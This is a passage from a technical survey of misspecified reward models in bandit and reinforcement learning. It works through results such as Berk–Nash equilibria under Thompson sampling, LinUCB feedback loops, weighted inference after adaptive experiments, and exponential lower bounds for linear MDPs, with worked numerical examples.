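Banerjee and Gopalan ran ε-greedy on ten reward vectors from the region where action 2 is best. Regret grew sublinearly and depended more on the difference in reward between the best and worst actions than on the misspecification level. A problem with a misspecification level of 9.02 and a reward difference of 12.07 had lower regret than one with a misspecification level of 0.23 and a reward difference of 50.69.

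### How restrictive the condition is

If the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the condition holds about 28% of the time, by the author's calculation. It holds in two-thirds of the cases where action 2 is best, in one-sixth of those where action 3 is best, and never where action 1 is best. By comparison, such rewards are exactly linear in the features with probability zero.

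The condition becomes much harder to meet as problems grow. With 1,000 actions and 50 features, there are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 actions, and the exact fit to each set must rank the same action first. Many of these fits extrapolate from actions with similar features, so a typical neural bandit probably doesn't meet the condition. In a contextual bandit, every exact fit must also rank the best action first in every context.

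The full test requires the true mean rewards, which a researcher can get from a simulator but a designer doesn't have in advance, since they are what the learner is meant to estimate. The features alone can sometimes rule out success. If one action's feature vector is an average of the others', no linear model can rank that action strictly first. In one of Banerjee and Gopalan's contexts, the features are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). The second vector is the average of the other two, so the middle action can never rank strictly first.

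Although Banerjee and Gopalan say they do not aim to show how to build better features, they construct nonlinear model classes for which nearly every problem meets the condition. With two actions, for example, the class could contain every pair of predictions that differ by exactly 0.01. The best fit in this class ranks any two unequal rewards correctly but usually gets the difference between them wrong. But these classes have almost as many free parameters as there are actions, so they give the learner little help with actions it has not tried.

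In the version published at the 2026 AISTATS conference, Banerjee and Gopalan offer their results as an explanation of why approximate value-based methods succeed in complex environments. This is plausible, but the 2024 simulations used rewards drawn from the robust region, so they don't show how often practical problems fall inside it.

### Errors smaller than the gap

Other guarantees limit the error relative to the gap, the amount by which an action's reward falls short of the best action's. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, assume that the linear model's error on each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, for some ρ below 1. The best action has a gap of zero, so the model must be exactly right about it. Every other prediction falls short of the best reward by at least (1 − ρ) times the gap, so the model still ranks the best action first.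 They prove that ordinary LinUCB has regret of order √T under this condition.

This result needs a small ρ, at most of order 1/(d√log T). Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* that a version of phased elimination works with a ρ of order 1/√d, which does not shrink as T grows. With 50 features, and ignoring constants, the prediction may be off by 0.14 for an action that is 1 worse than the best, but by only 0.0014 for an action that is 0.01 worse.

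Neither this condition nor Banerjee and Gopalan's implies the other. In the three-action problem, the rewards 3, 12 and 11 satisfy the gap-based definition with ρ = 1/7 but lie outside the robust observation region. The rewards 10, 12 and 11 lie inside the region but do not satisfy the gap-based definition for any ρ below 1.

The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues for linear contextual bandits instead requires the smallest gap to exceed about ε√d. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, but the model's errors may not, so their algorithm adds a round to its regression only if the chosen action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, ideally about the gap divided by √d. This keeps both the number of added rounds and the distortion from the model's errors below fixed limits.

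They tested the method on 100 fixed actions with 16 features, an error of 0.02 on every action and a smallest gap of about 0.18. Over 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm closely related to LinUCB had a total regret of 405, including 4.9 in the last 1,000 rounds. Data selection with a threshold of 0.05 reduced the total to 236 and had no regret in the last 1,000 rounds. With a threshold of 0.13, the average total rose to 1,790. Choosing the threshold well requires knowing the gap. An older algorithm, SupLinUCB, can be used without knowing the gap and also had no regret at the end, but its total was 748.

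The algorithm did well even though the simulated error was nearly 300 times larger than the theorem allows. With its constants included, the theorem requires an error below about 0.00007 in this experiment. The standard algorithm also did well. Its late regret of 4.9 means it chose a worse action in at most about 27 of the last 1,000 rounds.

In another experiment, the learner saw 512 features of a cat image and of a dog image and had to choose the cat. The reward was 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, so the gap was always 1. Zhang and colleagues kept only images for which a linear fit to the whole data set was off by at most ε. With ε at 0.5, that fit could separate the cats from the dogs, but their algorithm performed worse than with ε at 0.1 or less, whatever threshold they used. A learner may therefore fail to find a linear model that ranks the actions correctly, even when one exists.

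### When many actions are nearly tied

A single near-tie can make the smallest gap tiny. In the earlier worked example, a learner chooses among 1,000 new actions each round, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The best action beats the second-best by about 0.29 on average, but over 10,000 rounds the smallest gap is likely to be around 0.00003. With 50 features, the condition then allows an error of at most about 0.000004, while the best linear fit to a wide network with one hidden layer has a root-mean-square error of about 0.52.

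Confusing two actions whose rewards differ by 0.00003 loses only 0.00003. When many actions are nearly tied for best, a good one is easy to find even if the best is hard to identify. Under guarantees based on the smallest gap, this counts as a difficult problem, even though most of the likely mistakes lose little reward.

### A wrong prior and a wrong noise model

In Liu, Devraj and colleagues (2022), *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning*, the learner can represent the mean rewards but has the wrong prior and noise model. It assumes that the mean rewards have a Gaussian prior and that the noise is Gaussian, while the actual rewards are all 0 or 1. Over T rounds, its regret is at most a bound for a truly Gaussian problem plus

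γ√(2DT),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed prior over the mean rewards from the true one, and γ is the highest mean reward the learner could ever come to expect. Divided by T, this extra term goes to zero.

The theorem requires optimism, meaning that the learner's estimate of the best action's reward must, on average, be at least as high as the true reward. One way to ensure this is to make the assumed prior and noise diffuse, with large variances.

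Suppose each success rate is drawn from a beta(2, 2) distribution, a hump centred on 0.5. The paper's conditions for optimism then allow a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, and a noise variance of 3, although the true noise variance cannot exceed 0.25. After S successes in n trials, the Gaussian learner's posterior mean is (S + 2)/(n + 4), which is exactly the correct value. Its posterior variance is 3/(n + 4), more than 12 times the correct one. The wrong model therefore leaves the learner's estimates unchanged and only makes it explore too much.

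The excess exploration fades because the posterior variance shrinks with the number of trials, whatever the rewards. Unlike in a misspecified linear model, this does no harm here, because the posterior mean approaches the true success rate. With ten such actions, the extra term in the bound is at most about 0.086 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.0086 after a million. The rest of the bound for Thompson sampling is larger, at about 0.54 and 0.07.

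A narrow noise model can be much more harmful. Suppose the learner assumes a noise variance of 0.01, and an action with a success rate of 0.8 fails on its first trial. The learner then estimates the action's success rate at 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimate for a rival action has settled at 0.5, Thompson sampling will try the better action again only about once in three million rounds. With the diffuse model, the same failure leaves an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the learner soon tries the action again.

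A diffuse prior does not compensate for a missing nonlinearity. The Gaussian learner's prior allows any combination of mean rewards, but a linear model with fewer features than actions puts all its prior probability on reward vectors in its plane. Widening the prior over the weights only spreads that probability further along the plane. If the true rewards lie off the plane, D is infinite and the bound is useless.

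For example, suppose the rewards in the first example are reversed, so that the actions with features 3 and 1 have mean rewards of 18 and 20, respectively. The estimated weight ends up between 6 and 20, however wide the prior over θ is. The learner keeps choosing the action with feature 3 and loses an average of 2 per round.

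## Feedback between choices and data

The learner in the last example would have chosen the wrong action whatever data it had collected. In many problems, however, the learner's ranking of actions depends on the data, and so on its own earlier choices. This feedback can lead to a stable policy that is not the best one, lead to different policies on different runs, or continue forever.

### A best fit that moves with the policy

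Dai and colleagues analyse a monopolist who learns about demand while setting prices. In an example with the author's own numbers, customers buy 15 − 2p units on average at price p, and production costs nothing. Revenue peaks at about 28.1 when the price is 3.75. The firm wrongly believes that raising the price by 1 loses only one sale, so it models demand as w − p and estimates only the intercept w.

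If the firm charges 6, it sells 3 units on average, and the intercept that fits best is 9. If it charges 4, it sells 7 units and the best intercept is 11. In general the best fit is w = 15 − p, so which wrong model fits best depends on the price the firm charges.

Under the firm's model, the best price is w/2. A firm that charges 6 concludes that it should charge 4.5, and one that charges 4 concludes that it should charge 5.5. A firm that charges 5 sells 5 units, estimates an intercept w of 10 and concludes that 5 is the best price. Its prediction is exactly right at that price, so it has no reason to change the price, although its revenue of 25 is 11% below what it could earn.

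Economists call such an outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. It has two conditions:

- The learner's policy is optimal under its beliefs.
- Its beliefs give weight only to the models that best fit the data this policy generates, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

The second condition builds on Robert Berk's 1966 result that a Bayesian learner with wrong models and a fixed source of data comes to believe in the models closest to the truth in this sense. The condition does not depend on data that other policies would generate. The firm in equilibrium never charges a price of 4, so it does not discover that it would sell 7 units at that price instead of the 6 it expects.

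A learner does not always reach an equilibrium. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can cycle between prices forever. According to Dai and colleagues, later work mostly looked for conditions under which beliefs converge and assumed that the learner always takes the action that looks best. They study Thompson sampling, where the learner keeps experimenting while it is uncertain.

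### Two wrong models under Thompson sampling

In the simplest case, there are two actions, and rewards have normal noise with variance 1. The learner considers only two models, A and B, and draws one of them in each round according to its current belief.

The learner's belief is easiest to follow through its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Each reward adds to the log-odds or subtracts from them. If an action has true mean g, and the two models predict a and b for it, the average change is

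(a − b) × (g − (a + b)/2).

This is positive if the truth is closer to A's prediction and negative if it is closer to B's.

If models A and B both rank the same action first, Thompson sampling takes that action in every round, and regret grows linearly if the action is in fact the worse one. If action 1 is best under A and action 2 is best under B, there are three regimes, which Dai and colleagues call self-defeating, self-confirming and uniform dominance.

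| Author's own examples | Self-defeating | Self-confirming | Uniform dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True means of actions 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.65 |
| Model A | 1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Average change in log-odds from action 1 | −0.105 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Average change in log-odds from action 2 | +0.12 | −0.245 | +0.02 |
| Long-run belief | Never settles | A or B, depending on chance | A |
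| Long-run loss per round | 0.047 | 0.4 or 0 | 0.2 |

In the self-defeating example, each model greatly overestimates the mean reward of the action it ranks first. Model A predicts 1 for action 1, but the true mean of 0.5 is closer to B's prediction of 0.3. Model B predicts 0.9 for action 2, but the true mean of 0.4 is closer to A's prediction of 0.3. The more the learner believes in either model, the more evidence it collects for the other one. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief then fluctuates forever. Its distribution still converges to a fixed spread between 0 and 1. A single reward typically moves the log-odds by 0.6 or 0.7 through noise alone, so the learner can become nearly certain of one model before the evidence moves its belief back.

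Once the spread is stable, the average change in the log-odds must be zero. If the learner takes action 1 in a share q of the rounds, then −0.105q + 0.12(1 − q) = 0, so q is 8/15, or about 53%. The learner takes the worse action in the other 47%, so its long-run average loss is 0.047 per round, compared with 0.05 for choosing at random.

The calculation does not depend on how the learner explores. Dai and colleagues point out that the truth and the models determine the direction of the evidence, not the decision rule. A greedy Bayesian learner would switch actions each time its belief crossed a threshold, and its belief would fluctuate differently from a Thompson sampler's. But its log-odds would still have to balance, so it would also take action 1 in 53% of rounds and lose just as much.

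In the self-confirming example, each model is exactly right about the action it ranks first and wrong about the other. Action 1 therefore produces evidence for A, and action 2 produces evidence for B. The belief eventually converges on one of the two models. If it converges on A, the learner takes action 1 forever and loses 0.4 per round. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the prior and on chance in the early rewards. When the probability of A is above about 75%, the belief moves towards A on average, and below that it moves towards B. The author calculates, treating the log-odds as a continuous random walk, that about a quarter of runs from an even prior end with the worse action.

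Forced exploration does not easily undo this. Suppose an ε-greedy learner is nearly certain of A and picks at random in 10% of rounds, so that it takes action 2 in 5% of rounds. Those trials are, on average, strong evidence against A. But the other 95% of rounds support A, and the average change per round is 0.95 × 0.08 − 0.05 × 0.245, or about +0.064. The learner becomes more certain of A even though action 2 regularly yields more reward than A predicts. It would have to pick at random in about half of rounds to reverse the trend. A learner that kept a separate average for each action would find the better action from the same 5% of rounds.

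Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, so the learner's belief converges on that model from any starting point. Dai and colleagues list the average regret in this regime as zero, but that holds only if the better-fitting model also ranks the better action first. In the table's example, model A is closer to the truth on both actions, but it ranks the worse one first. It predicts 0.6 and 0.5, and the true values are 0.45 and 0.65. The learner becomes certain of A, so it chooses the worse action and loses 0.2 per round.

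Small changes in the true means can move a learner from one regime to another. Dai and colleagues simulated all three regimes with the same two models, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), using 300 runs of 500 rounds. True means of (0.6, 0.2) gave the self-confirming regime, (0.7, −0.7) gave uniform dominance, and (−0.2, −0.6) gave the self-defeating regime. The runs behaved as the theory predicts.

### Prices that never settle

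In the monopolist example, the outcome depends on which models the firm considers. Suppose the firm still assumes a slope of 1 but considers only two intercepts, 12 and 8. The best price is 6 under the first and 4 under the second. At a price of 6, the models predict sales of 6 and 2, and the firm sells 3, which supports the intercept of 8. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4, and the firm sells 7, which supports the intercept of 12. The evidence is equally strong in both directions, so a firm that uses Thompson sampling never settles on one price and charges each half the time. Its average revenue is 23, compared with 28 if it always charged 4.

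With a continuous range of intercepts and a firm that always charges the price that looks best, the price would settle at 5. Dai and colleagues stress that the same wrong slope gives a stable equilibrium in this case and endless fluctuation in the other.

They also prove that the price can keep fluctuating only if the firm underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. If the firm overestimates this sensitivity, it will eventually settle on one price, which may be the wrong one.

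A firm might be able to diagnose its regime in advance by working out which model the evidence at each price would support, but only if it knew the true average demand at each price. A firm that knew this could simply compare the revenues, so the diagnosis is more useful to a researcher with a simulator, or to a firm that wants to explain price changes it has already seen.

With more than two models, the learner's belief can balance among all of them only if some mixture of their preferred actions produces no net evidence for or against any model. Dai and colleagues show that if the average evidence from each action points in a random direction, such a balance exists with probability 2^(1−M) for M models, which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. A learner with many candidate models will therefore usually discard most of them, and belief in the few that remain may then fluctuate or lock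 in, as it can with two models. Real models often resemble each other, so their evidence may not point in random directions. The theory also covers only finite sets of models, whereas a linear agent chooses among infinitely many possible weight values.

### A linear learner with two possible endings

Guo and Xu found similar feedback in LinUCB, using an example small enough to solve by hand. The context is −4 or 1, with equal probability. The mean reward is 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the second, whatever the context. The learner models each action's reward as a slope times the context, with no intercept, so it cannot represent either of these constant means.

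Take an action with mean reward c, and let p be the share of its pulls that the learner made at context −4. The least-squares slope is the average of context times reward, divided by the average of the squared context. The first average is −4pc + (1 − p)c and the second is 16p + (1 − p), so the slope is

c(1 − 5p)/(1 + 15p).

The action's reward is always c, so the fitted slope varies only with the contexts in which the learner used the action. The slope is c if the learner used the action only at context 1, and −c/4 if only at context −4. It changes sign when p, the share of uses at context −4, is 1/5. These values ignore the ridge penalty, which becomes negligible as data accumulate.

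Once LinUCB's exploration bonuses are small, the learner takes the action with the larger slope at context 1 and the action with the smaller slope at context −4. It therefore always assigns a different action to each context. Both possible assignments are self-consistent.

| Author's own calculation | First action (pays 1/2) | Second action (pays 1/12) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1: context where the learner uses it | 1 | −4 |
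| Outcome 1: fitted slope | 1/2 | −1/48 |
| Outcome 2: context where the learner uses it | −4 | 1 |
| Outcome 2: fitted slope | −1/8 | 1/12 |

In outcome 1, the learner correctly predicts 1/2 for the first action at context 1, but its prediction of −2 for that action at context −4 is badly wrong. It never tests the wrong prediction, because the second action looks better at context −4. Outcome 2 is the mirror image. In both outcomes, the learner's predictions are exactly right for every choice it makes, so both are Berk–Nash equilibria.

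The best policy, taking the first action in both contexts, is not a possible outcome because the first action's slope would have to be both larger and smaller than the second's. A learner that started with this policy would soon abandon it. Using the first action equally often in both contexts would give that action a slope of −3/34, or about −0.09, so at context 1 the learner would predict a negative reward for the better action. If its few trials of the second action were also evenly spread, that action's slope would be about −0.015, so the learner would switch to the second action at context 1 and end up in outcome 2.

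In each outcome, the learner takes the worse action in half of all rounds and loses 5/12 each time. Its average loss is 5/24, or about 0.21, per step, the same as choosing at random. A bandit that ignored the context would outperform this linear learner. It would keep one average reward for each action and learn that the first action is better, so its average loss would tend to zero. Adding an intercept for each action removes the problem, because the linear model can then represent a constant reward and is well-specified.

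Guo and Xu simulated the example 2,500 times, for 10,000 steps each. They modified LinUCB so that it took every action with probability at least 1%. At the end of the runs, the fitted slopes clustered around two values, and so did the probability of taking a given action at context −4. Early randomness determined which cluster a run ended in. When they replaced LinUCB with random choice, there was only one cluster.

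Forced exploration does not change the loss in this example, because it gains as much reward in one context as it loses in the other. It can, however, change the number of outcomes. By the author's calculation, if every action has a probability of at least about 23%, outcome 1 is no longer self-consistent and every run ends in outcome 2, where the learner still loses 5/24 per step.

The feedback can also prevent the learner from settling. If the two rewards were −1/2 and −1/12, each action would look bad in the context where the learner used it and good in the other, so the learner would keep swapping them. Guo and Xu created both kinds of behaviour with measurement error instead of a missing intercept. In two of their environments, the true context is 0 or −1 and the learner sees a noisy reading of 1 or −2. In one, the rewards are 3 and 1 times the true context, and by the author's calculation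 a greedy linear learner keeps swapping the actions. In the other, the multiples are −3 and −1, and the learner can settle on either assignment.

### Learning from the data afterwards

Guo and Xu are mainly interested in what researchers can conclude after an experiment. After a trial of a health app, for example, researchers may want a confidence interval for how much the effect of a message depends on the user's situation. The 2025 version of Guo and Xu's paper adds a concern about replication. If the learner's policy does not converge to the same limit in every run, a second team repeating the experiment under identical conditions may get a different result.

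Researchers first need a target that does not depend on the learner's policy. One choice is the best linear projection over the natural distribution of contexts. For the first action in the two-context example, this target is the slope at p = 1/2, about −0.088. Ordinary regression on the learner's data does not recover this slope. With 1% forced exploration, the regression gives about 0.41 in outcome 1 and −0.125 in outcome 2.

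Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias by dividing each observation's contribution by the probability with which the learner chose that action. The estimate for an action is the θ that solves

Σ (1/π) x(r − xθ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the rounds in which the learner took the action, and π is the probability it gave the action in that round. In outcome 1, the learner takes the first action at context −4 with a probability of 1%. Over 10,000 steps, context −4 occurs about 5,000 times, so there are about 50 such observations, each with a weight of 100. At context 1 there are about 4,950 observations with weights of about 1.01. Both contexts therefore have a total weight of about 5,000, as they would if the learner had always taken the first action. The same reasoning works in outcome 2, so the estimate approaches −0.088 in both.

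The method needs no model of the reward, but the experimenter has to record the probabilities, and none of them can be zero. The estimate is also less precise, because a few observations carry half the weight. The loss of precision depends on the outcome: if the noise has variance 1, the author calculates a standard error of about 0.034 in outcome 1, where the rare observations are at context −4, and 0.010 in outcome 2. Estimates from many runs are then a mixture of a wide bell curve and a narrow one, whereas standard confidence intervals are based on a single bell curve. In Guo and Xu's simulations, the weighted estimates were clearly non-normal under LinUCB but normal under random choice.

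### Conditions for a stable policy

Guo and Xu's main theorem shows that the weighted estimates become normally distributed if the inverse of each choice probability, scaled by a rate fixed in advance for each action, converges to a fixed function of the context. The scaling allows a policy to meet this stability condition while taking some actions less and less often. Guo and Xu identify two kinds of learner that meet the condition even when the reward model is wrong.

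The first kind of learner ignores the context. Versions of ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling that keep only an average for each action are stable if one action is strictly best on average and every action keeps a minimum probability. That minimum can shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/√t, and regret relative to the best single action is then sublinear. Ignoring the context prevents these learners from benefiting from it, but also avoids errors from modelling it incorrectly.

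The second kind uses the context but responds to it smoothly. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(score/γ), where the score is the action's predicted reward and γ is the temperature. A small change in the predictions therefore changes the probabilities only slightly. With LinUCB, by contrast, a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch the choice. Guo and Xu prove that the fitted weights converge if the temperature is high enough and every action keeps a fixed minimum probability. The limit need not be the best linear fit, or optimal in any other sense.

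Their proof gives an explicit temperature that is sufficient for stability. The author calculates that it is about 136,000 for the two-context example with a minimum probability of 5% and noise of variance 1. At that temperature, actions with predicted rewards of 1 and 0 have almost exactly the same probability, so the learner chooses practically at random. Their simulations used a temperature of 1. The theorem therefore explains why smoothness helps, but it doesn't guarantee stability at temperatures low enough for a learner to make much use of its predictions.

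### Tests of the weighted estimator

Guo and Xu tested the estimator in five environments with four ways of collecting data: random choice, an ε-greedy learner that ignores the context, and two Boltzmann learners, one that fitted its weights by ridge regression and one that adjusted them slightly after each observation. They left out LinUCB because it does not meet their conditions. They measured coverage, the share of 2,500 runs in which a 95% confidence interval contained the true value of the target.

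For random choice and the two Boltzmann learners, coverage was between 93% and 95% in every environment. The ε-greedy learner was less reliable. Its minimum probability shrank over time, so its rare observations had very large weights. Its coverage was somewhat too low in two environments and too high in a third, where the intervals were wider than necessary. In the environments where it did worst, its estimates had ten to a hundred times the variance of the other learners' estimates.

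The five environments are the two with the hard noisy readings, one with normally distributed measurement error, one with polynomial rewards and one with rewards from a neural network. The network has only one ReLU unit per action. The context is a single number x, and the reward of each action is max(0, θx). As with the single-unit network discussed earlier, the best linear fit causes no regret if the context is distributed evenly around zero, even though the linear model is misspecified. Good coverage in this environment is consistent with the theory, which does not depend on the shape of the reward function, but this is a much milder test than a wide network with many inputs would be.

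They also used the weighted estimator to predict the average reward of a policy other than the one that collected the data. In two of the five environments, its predictions varied less than those of two existing methods, which also fit a model of the reward. In the other three, its predictions varied about as much as theirs.

The most realistic test used data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of a phone app that could suggest physical activity up to five times a day. Guo and Xu pooled the records of 37 participants and drew each simulated context at random from the pool. The contexts included recent step counts, the temperature, whether the person was at home, and a measure of how many suggestions they had recently received. The reward was a linear function of these variables, with weights estimated from the trial. The learner received only a noisy version of the measure of recent suggestions,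 which made its linear model misspecified. The target was how much recent suggestions change the effect of a new one, since people may get used to them.

Over 2,000 runs of 10,000 steps, the 95% intervals had coverage of 94.6% to 95.1% across the four ways of collecting data. With five times as much variance in the measurement error, coverage was still 95.6%, but the intervals were wider. The estimator requires this variance as an input, and a real trial would have to estimate it. The interval widths were also computed from the true contexts, which are known only in a simulation. For real data, Guo and Xu give another formula that uses only what the learner observes. The simulation also drew each context independently, so a suggestion did not affect the person's count of recent suggestions at the next step, whereas in the actual trial it did.

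All these tests measure whether researchers can draw valid conclusions from the data, not how much reward the learner earned. The two can differ widely. A Boltzmann learner with a temperature of 1 is stable in the two-context example, where by the author's calculation its fitted slopes have only one self-consistent pair of values. With those slopes, it takes the better action about 48% of the time at context 1 and 58% of the time at context −4. It loses about 0.196 per step, nearly as much as random choice (0.208), while the bandit that ignores the context eventually loses almost nothing.

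## Misspecification in multi-step problems

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit problem, the learner has to judge an action partly by the state it leads to. An error about one state can then spoil decisions in every state that leads to it.

### How a one-step error spreads

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less: the sum multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This number is also called the effective horizon. The action values of the best policy, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

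Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q*(s′, a′)).

The right-hand side is the Bellman backup of Q*. Value iteration starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with its backup.

In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, continuing from state 1 leads to state 2, and continuing from state 2 leads to state 3, both without reward. State 3 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so it is worth 10, state 2 is worth 9 and state 1 is worth 8.1. In state 1 the learner can instead stop and collect 7.7, which is worse than continuing.

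Suppose the learner's model is right except that it sets the reward in state 3 to 0.9. The learner then values the three states at 7.29, 8.1 and 9, so it stops in state 1 and loses 0.4, even though it models state 1 perfectly. Stopping also prevents the visits to state 3 that would have corrected the error.

The Bellman residual is the amount by which a predicted value differs from its one-step backup. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule for a fixed policy: the prediction error at a state is the discounted sum of the residuals at that state and at the states visited after it. With residuals δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the error in state 1 is δ₁ + 0.9δ₂ + 8.1δ₃. If no residual exceeds ε in magnitude, no prediction is off by more than ε/(1 − γ).

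Errors can also multiply when the learner fits each backup with a limited model class. Suppose a problem has two states and one feature, which equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Both states lead to the second, and there are no rewards. The true value is therefore zero everywhere, and a weight of zero represents it exactly. But if the learner starts from a nonzero weight θ, the backup is 2γθ in both states, and the least-squares fit to it has a weight of 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.9, the weight grows by 8% per iteration and reaches about 47 times its starting value after 50 iterations.

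### Three meanings of "linear"

In the two-state problem, value iteration diverges even though the optimal values are exactly linear. Theorists therefore distinguish several conditions. Let φ(s, a) be the feature vector of a state and action.

- **Linear optimal values:** some weights θ satisfy Q*(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ everywhere. This restricts a single function.
- **Linear Markov decision process:** the rewards are linear in the features, and so is the probability of every next state, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′).
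- **Small inherent Bellman error:** the backup of every linear function is close to some linear function.

A linear Markov decision process is easiest to picture when the features are probabilities. The environment has d fixed distributions over next states, and φ(s, a) gives the probability that the next state is drawn from each one. The backup of any function, linear or not, is then linear in φ.

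Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, define the inherent Bellman error, here called B, using the backup of each linear function with predictions in the permitted range. B is the largest difference between a backup and the linear function closest to it, over all starting functions, states and actions. In the two-state problem, the backup is the same in both states, but every function in the class has twice the value in the second state that it has in the first, so even the closest one misses the backup by a third of the backup's size.

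Every linear Markov decision process has B = 0, but Zanette and colleagues show that some processes with B = 0 are not linear. They also compare B = 0 with a fourth condition, that the values of every policy are linear, and prove that neither implies the other. The two-state problem satisfies the fourth condition, since its only policy has a value of zero, but its B is large.

In *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021) allow the rewards and transition probabilities to be off by up to ε. With H steps per episode, every policy's action values are then within Hε of a linear function.

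### An exponential lower bound

Value iteration's divergence is the failure of one algorithm, but Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that in some problems with exactly linear optimal values, no online algorithm can learn efficiently, even though the best action beats every other by a fixed margin. The number of samples needed grows exponentially in the number of features d or the number of steps H, whichever is smaller.

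In their construction, each state i has a unit vector v(i), and the inner product of any two different states' vectors lies between −1/4 and 1/4. An action at state i is the choice of another state j. Let p = v(i)ᵀv(j) + 1/2, so p lies between 1/4 and 3/4. One state, k, is the secret target.

- Choosing k gives a reward of p and ends the episode.
- Choosing any other j gives a reward of −p/2. The learner then moves to j with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends.

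A learner that reaches j can choose k next and earn v(j)ᵀv(k) + 1/2. So choosing j is worth

−p/2 + p × (v(j)ᵀv(k) + 1/2) = p × v(j)ᵀv(k).

The penalty exactly cancels the 1/2, so the optimal values are linear in the features p × v(j), with weights v(k). Choosing k is worth at least 1/4, and any other choice is worth at most 3/16.

Neither the features nor the penalties depend on k. The learner gets information about k only by choosing it or by surviving to the last step, where the rewards depend on it. At least a quarter of the surviving episodes end at every step, so with 50 steps fewer than one in a million reach the last one, and the learner has to guess k.

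The guarantee holds only when the number of actions is very large, about e^(d/128), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features that is about 2,500 actions, and with 2,000 it is about 6 million. With 50 features, the formula guarantees nothing. Like the needle-in-a-haystack example, the result is a warning about high-dimensional problems.

Whether efficient learning is possible also depends on how the learner may use the environment. A generative model is a simulator that the learner can start from any state. With one, the learner could go straight to the last step and work out v(k) from the rewards of d suitable choices. Wang and colleagues note that a generative model always makes efficient learning possible when there is a fixed margin. Weisz and colleagues showed in 2020 that without a margin, even a generative model is not enough. An algorithm that does well by resetting a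 simulator may therefore fail where it has to reach each state by its own actions.

### Bounds proportional to the error

Stronger conditions give guarantees that worsen gradually with the error. Lattimore and colleagues assume that the values of every policy, and not only the best one, are within ε of a linear function. Their learner has a generative model and uses approximate policy iteration:

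1. Pick a small, well-spread set of state–action pairs.
2. Estimate the value of each by running the current policy from it many times.
3. Extend these estimates to all pairs by least squares.
4. Switch to the policy that is greedy under the estimates, and return to the second step.

The least-squares step turns an error of ε into one of order ε√d, for the same reason as in bandits. These errors accumulate over the iterations to order ε√d/(1 − γ). A greedy policy based on values that are off by e can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ), because it may choose a suboptimal action at every step. The total loss is therefore of order ε√d/(1 − γ)².

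| Author's own calculation, d = 50 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| ε√d/(1 − γ)² for ε = 0.01 | 7 | 707 |
| ε at which the bound reaches the highest possible value | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

With γ = 0.99, the bound is useless even though the linear model is never off by more than a ten-thousandth of the highest value. The table also makes the bounds look tighter than they are, because it leaves out constants. With the constants from the proof, the bound for γ = 0.9 is about 200 instead of 7, and it is informative only when ε is below roughly 0.0005. These figures are limits on what the theorem guarantees, not estimates of how much the algorithm would actually lose.

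Zanette and colleagues dispense with the generative model, so their learner has to explore. Over K episodes of H steps with d features at each step, its regret is at most of order

Hd√K + H√d × B × K.

The second term leaves a regret floor of H√d × B per episode. If values lie between −1 and 1, d = 50 and B = 0.01, the floor is about 0.7 for episodes of 10 steps and about 7 for episodes of 100 steps, which is more than the whole range of values. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve the general guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

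The Eleanor algorithm cannot add an exploration bonus in each state as LinUCB does. A bonus would make the value function nonlinear, and a small B guarantees nothing about the backups of nonlinear functions. Eleanor instead considers the weights for all steps together and chooses the plausible combination that gives the highest value at the start.

Zanette and colleagues left open how to do this search efficiently. Later work solves special cases with B = 0. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) covers problems with few actions, and *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) covers problems where the current state and action determine the next state.

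For nearly linear Markov decision processes, Vial and colleagues give an algorithm that can be run and does not need ε as an input. Its floor is of order √d × H²ε per episode. With 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and the same d and ε, this is again about 7 out of a possible 10. The extra factor of H arises because ε here measures the error in a single transition, which can change the value of all later steps. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies problems whose random part evolves independently of the learner's actions. Its regret bound also contains a term proportional to the inherent Bellman error times the number of episodes.

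### Learning from a fixed data set

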